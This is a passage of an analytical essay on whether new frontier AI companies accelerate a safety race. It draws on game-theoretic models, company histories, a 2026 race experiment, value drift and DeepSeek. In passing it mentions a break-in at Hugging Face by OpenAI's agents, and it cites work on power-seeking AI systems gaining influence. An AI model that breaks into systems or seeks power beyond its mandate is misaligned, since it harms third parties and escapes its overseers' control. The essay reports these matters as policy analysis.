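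In the auction, the centrist bids nothing and never wins, while the two radicals spend a total of 0.75. In a lottery, where a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, the centrist wins 20% of the time and total spending is 0.4. Adding more centrists to the auction doesn't change the result, because no centrist has as much to fear as the two radicals have from each other.

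If small differences in effort decide who builds AGI, a developer acceptable to everyone is unlikely to build it. The comparison assumes that the contestants dislike each other equally and face the same costs, so a moderate company with much cheaper computing power could still win. These numbers are also hard to extend to a race among five companies. *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information and Identity-Dependent Externalities* (Klose and Kovenock, 2014) shows that when losers care who wins, a contest can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and even identical contestants may fare differently.

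### Whether each new company sped up the others

Distrust of Google and its laboratory DeepMind led to the founding of OpenAI in 2015, and disagreements with OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that short-term commercial pressure would not affect its work. By then DeepMind, the laboratory that had worried Altman in 2015, had four competitors whose founders said they were more careful or better motivated than another developer.

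A founder who considers only the first step of such a chain will underestimate the loss of safety. Suppose a developer with an enmity of 0.4 expects an even race and a 10% loss of safety. It would accept a loss of up to 25%, so it enters. If two more companies follow and each removes another 10% of the remaining safety, the total loss is 27%. With four equally strong companies, the developer's chance of winning also falls to 25%, which lowers its limit to 14%. OpenAI's founders could not have predicted Anthropic or xAI specifically, but others were likely to use the same argument, since any confident person can.

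New AI companies don't necessarily make older ones move faster, but the clearest evidence that they did comes from chatbots. OpenAI reportedly hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. ChatGPT's success then led Google to declare an internal "code red", as the newsletter *AI Roundup 147* reports. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the general public. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and two months later merged its research group Google Brain with DeepMind.

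Three years later, the positions had reversed. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that OpenAI declared its own "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3. According to *AI Roundup 147*, Altman put off work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant, and ordered daily calls and temporary staff transfers to improve ChatGPT.

OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from building AGI first, but their most successful product, ChatGPT, apparently made Google hurry. That is fairly good evidence of self-defeat, but it concerns products, and releasing a chatbot sooner isn't the same as building AGI sooner. Google might also have released a chatbot within a year anyway. The projects that Altman postponed in 2025 were commercial and had little to do with safety. Google delayed the Deep Think version of Gemini 3 for safety evaluations, so at least one company was willing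 to wait during the race.

There is less evidence about the other two companies, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. There is no comparable account of xAI forcing a rival to release a product. Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing before its final product, so its rivals had little to react to, though it still competed with them for researchers and money.

The race experiment mentioned earlier can test reactions more directly, because both players faced the same rules and the researchers recorded every move. They recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

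Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If the rival played Safe, playing Safe earned 1 unit and playing Unsafe earned 2.4. If the rival played Unsafe, playing Safe earned 0.6 and playing Unsafe earned 2. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, and players who tied split them. A player who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds they had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

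Under these rules, a player can beat a rival who always plays Safe by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds, which carries only a 10% risk even in the most dangerous version. But if both players always choose Unsafe in that version, each can expect about 7 units, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their risk-taking in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices in the race. They did play Unsafe more often when the maximum was 10%, a version the researchers added later.

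The findings about competition come from a later analysis of the same data. A rival's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player who had just played Safe would switch to Unsafe in the next round. Falling behind mattered less than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis excluded first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were ahead.

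Even the response to a rival is uncertain. The effect was smaller and just missed significance (p = 0.057) in the researchers' planned statistical model, which allows for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others.

If the pattern is real, a new company makes others less careful mainly when they see it cutting corners, and a new company that visibly avoids cutting corners may do less harm than the race model predicts. The experiment didn't test whether caring about values makes people race harder, because the players competed only for money. The players also weren't running companies, and more than half of them came from South Africa or Poland.

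### How competing can change a company

Racing can also defeat a developer's purpose by changing the developer's values. Parfit, whom Adams quotes, calls a theory indirectly individually self-defeating when a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives them achieves those aims less well. A company founded to protect certain values might take a series of steps to stay in the race, each reasonable at the time, and end up with different values.

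Investors are one likely cause, as the end of OpenAI's profit cap suggests. A need for revenue, like the one Anthropic's computing bills create, can have the same effect without pressure from investors.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may manage to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. In 1975, researchers working on new DNA techniques met at Asilomar in California to keep their work from running ahead of their understanding of its risks. Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result, even though the company had a regulator and a long-term commercial interest in building safe aircraft. But Boeing wasn't racing for its values, and a company that is might resist commercial pressure for longer, or might find it easier to excuse a shortcut.

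Competing can also make a company more secretive. OpenAI began by promising to share its research, but when it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Secrecy doesn't always make a race more dangerous. In the race model, two teams took fewer risks when they knew nothing about each other's capabilities than when they knew everything. But a company that hides its work also hides its precautions, so its rivals have to guess how careful it is.

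Knowing about the danger may not be enough to prevent it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe two teams that both understand how hard alignment is and still move resources away from safety to beat each other. They add that security is harder to set up in a hurry, so a race also makes theft or accidental release more likely. The scenario is hypothetical, but it fits Coxon's account of Anthropic.

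A company can also change without anyone in it changing their mind. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, resigned around the same time as Coxon and warned that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. If the people who most want to slow down keep leaving, those who remain will be keener to continue. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI systems that don't prioritize gaining power will lose influence to those that do, even if each system does what its owners want. Across the industry, cautious companies could similarly lose influence to bolder ones.

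It is hard to tell whether the race changed the people in it or revealed what they were already like. Emails from 2017 show OpenAI's founders seeking an overwhelming hardware advantage and negotiating over shares less than two years after its launch, before they had any outside investors to please. Some of what looks like corruption by the race may be what founders confident enough to enter it would have done anyway.

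Anthropic's recent conduct counts against the idea that money has taken over completely. It refused the Pentagon's terms and announced its training delay eleven days after its shares began trading. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, by Amodei's account, no safety incident had forced the delay. It adds that the company had started training sensitive models on isolated computers and had fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Altman suggested OpenAI might postpone its share offering to concentrate on safety. These are the companies' own statements, and protecting a model from thieves also serves a company's commercial interests. Still, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have waited more than eleven days before telling its new shareholders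 about a delay.

The change is easiest to see in the commitments that the companies have dropped or stopped mentioning, such as Anthropic's commitment to pause alone and OpenAI's to help a rival. The values of the people in charge may have changed much less than the promises they are willing to make. The difference matters little to outsiders, because it is hard to rely on a value that a company won't commit to.

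### Worse rivals, safety research and copied rules

Defenders of entry can accept much of this and reply that staying out would have been worse. DeepSeek is their best current example. Transformer found no mention of safety tests in the document accompanying DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in December 2025, though DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them. But DeepSeek let anyone download the model, so users can easily remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. Transformer thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

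A reckless rival does strengthen the case for entry. Suppose the rival alone would be 50% safe. If a 90% safe entrant had an even chance of winning, but competition lowered the rival's safety to 40%, average safety would still rise from 50% to 65%. This argument works only if the reckless company would otherwise have led. DeepSeek began in 2023, so it can't have been the alternative to OpenAI in 2015 or to Anthropic in 2021. In 2015 the alternative was DeepMind, whose founders were already worried about AI before OpenAI existed. DeepSeek was also slightly behind the best American models, and companies that follow learn from the leaders what is possible and what sells, so without OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepSeek would probably have moved more slowly too.

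Using the reply to excuse racing can also intensify the race. Transformer points out that DeepSeek's apparent negligence strengthens the argument for American companies to cut corners too, since dangerous models will exist whatever they do. A Chinese company could make the same argument by citing the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Safety research is a better defence, because it can benefit every developer, including the rival that wins. In the condition above, it raises s₁. If a developer with an enmity of 0.1 and an even chance of winning reduced the world's safety by 15% through haste, its research would have to raise the remaining safety by about 11% to make entry worthwhile. Nobody can measure the loss or the gain today, but this is the right comparison to attempt. A developer should count only research that would not have happened without its entry.

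Safety researchers need access to frontier models to study them, but they don't need to compete to build them. In 2021, a researcher who wanted that access more or less had to work for a company that trained such models. METR's staff now examine Anthropic's data from inside the company without building a rival to Claude. If such access becomes common, safety research will be a weaker reason to start another frontier AI company.

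Some safety research can also make danger arrive sooner. Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deploying its results. A breakthrough that makes one AI system reliably serve one owner could lead companies to release many such systems for different owners before anyone understands how they will affect one another. The breakthrough would still be useful, but the world would need research on those interactions sooner.

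Defenders also point to rules that spread from one company to another, such as safety frameworks and the promise to admit outside evaluators. But similar policies aren't always copied. According to Business Standard, Demis Hassabis had already proposed an industry body in July that would test frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. The summer's hacking incidents also gave every company a reason to become more cautious at the same time.

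AI companies have also been quicker to copy each other's support for slowing down than to copy restraint. International Business Times reports that soon after their leaders endorsed slowing down, Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, OpenAI began introducing a GPT-6 version of ChatGPT for paying users, and Google announced an AI agent for the workplace. A cheap model or a new interface doesn't necessarily advance the frontier, so the companies didn't break their word, but these releases show that they kept competing for customers as before.

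Better records could help show whether entrants speed up a race or improve one that would have happened anyway. A company's internal schedules would show which release dates moved, and which tests it shortened or dropped, after it learned what a rival was doing. Such records can become public, as emails did in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI's schedule for launching ChatGPT in November 2022 would be especially useful, because the claim that Anthropic's chatbot prompted the launch rests on unnamed sources.

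Researchers could also watch how rivals respond when a company holds back. If Anthropic's presence drives its rivals, some of them should slow down too while it delays its next model until January. If they would race regardless, they should keep their schedules and try to take Anthropic's place. But six weeks is a short time, and the same incidents or new law might slow all the companies down. Evaluators inside several companies could partly allow for this by comparing training plans from before and after Anthropic's announcement.
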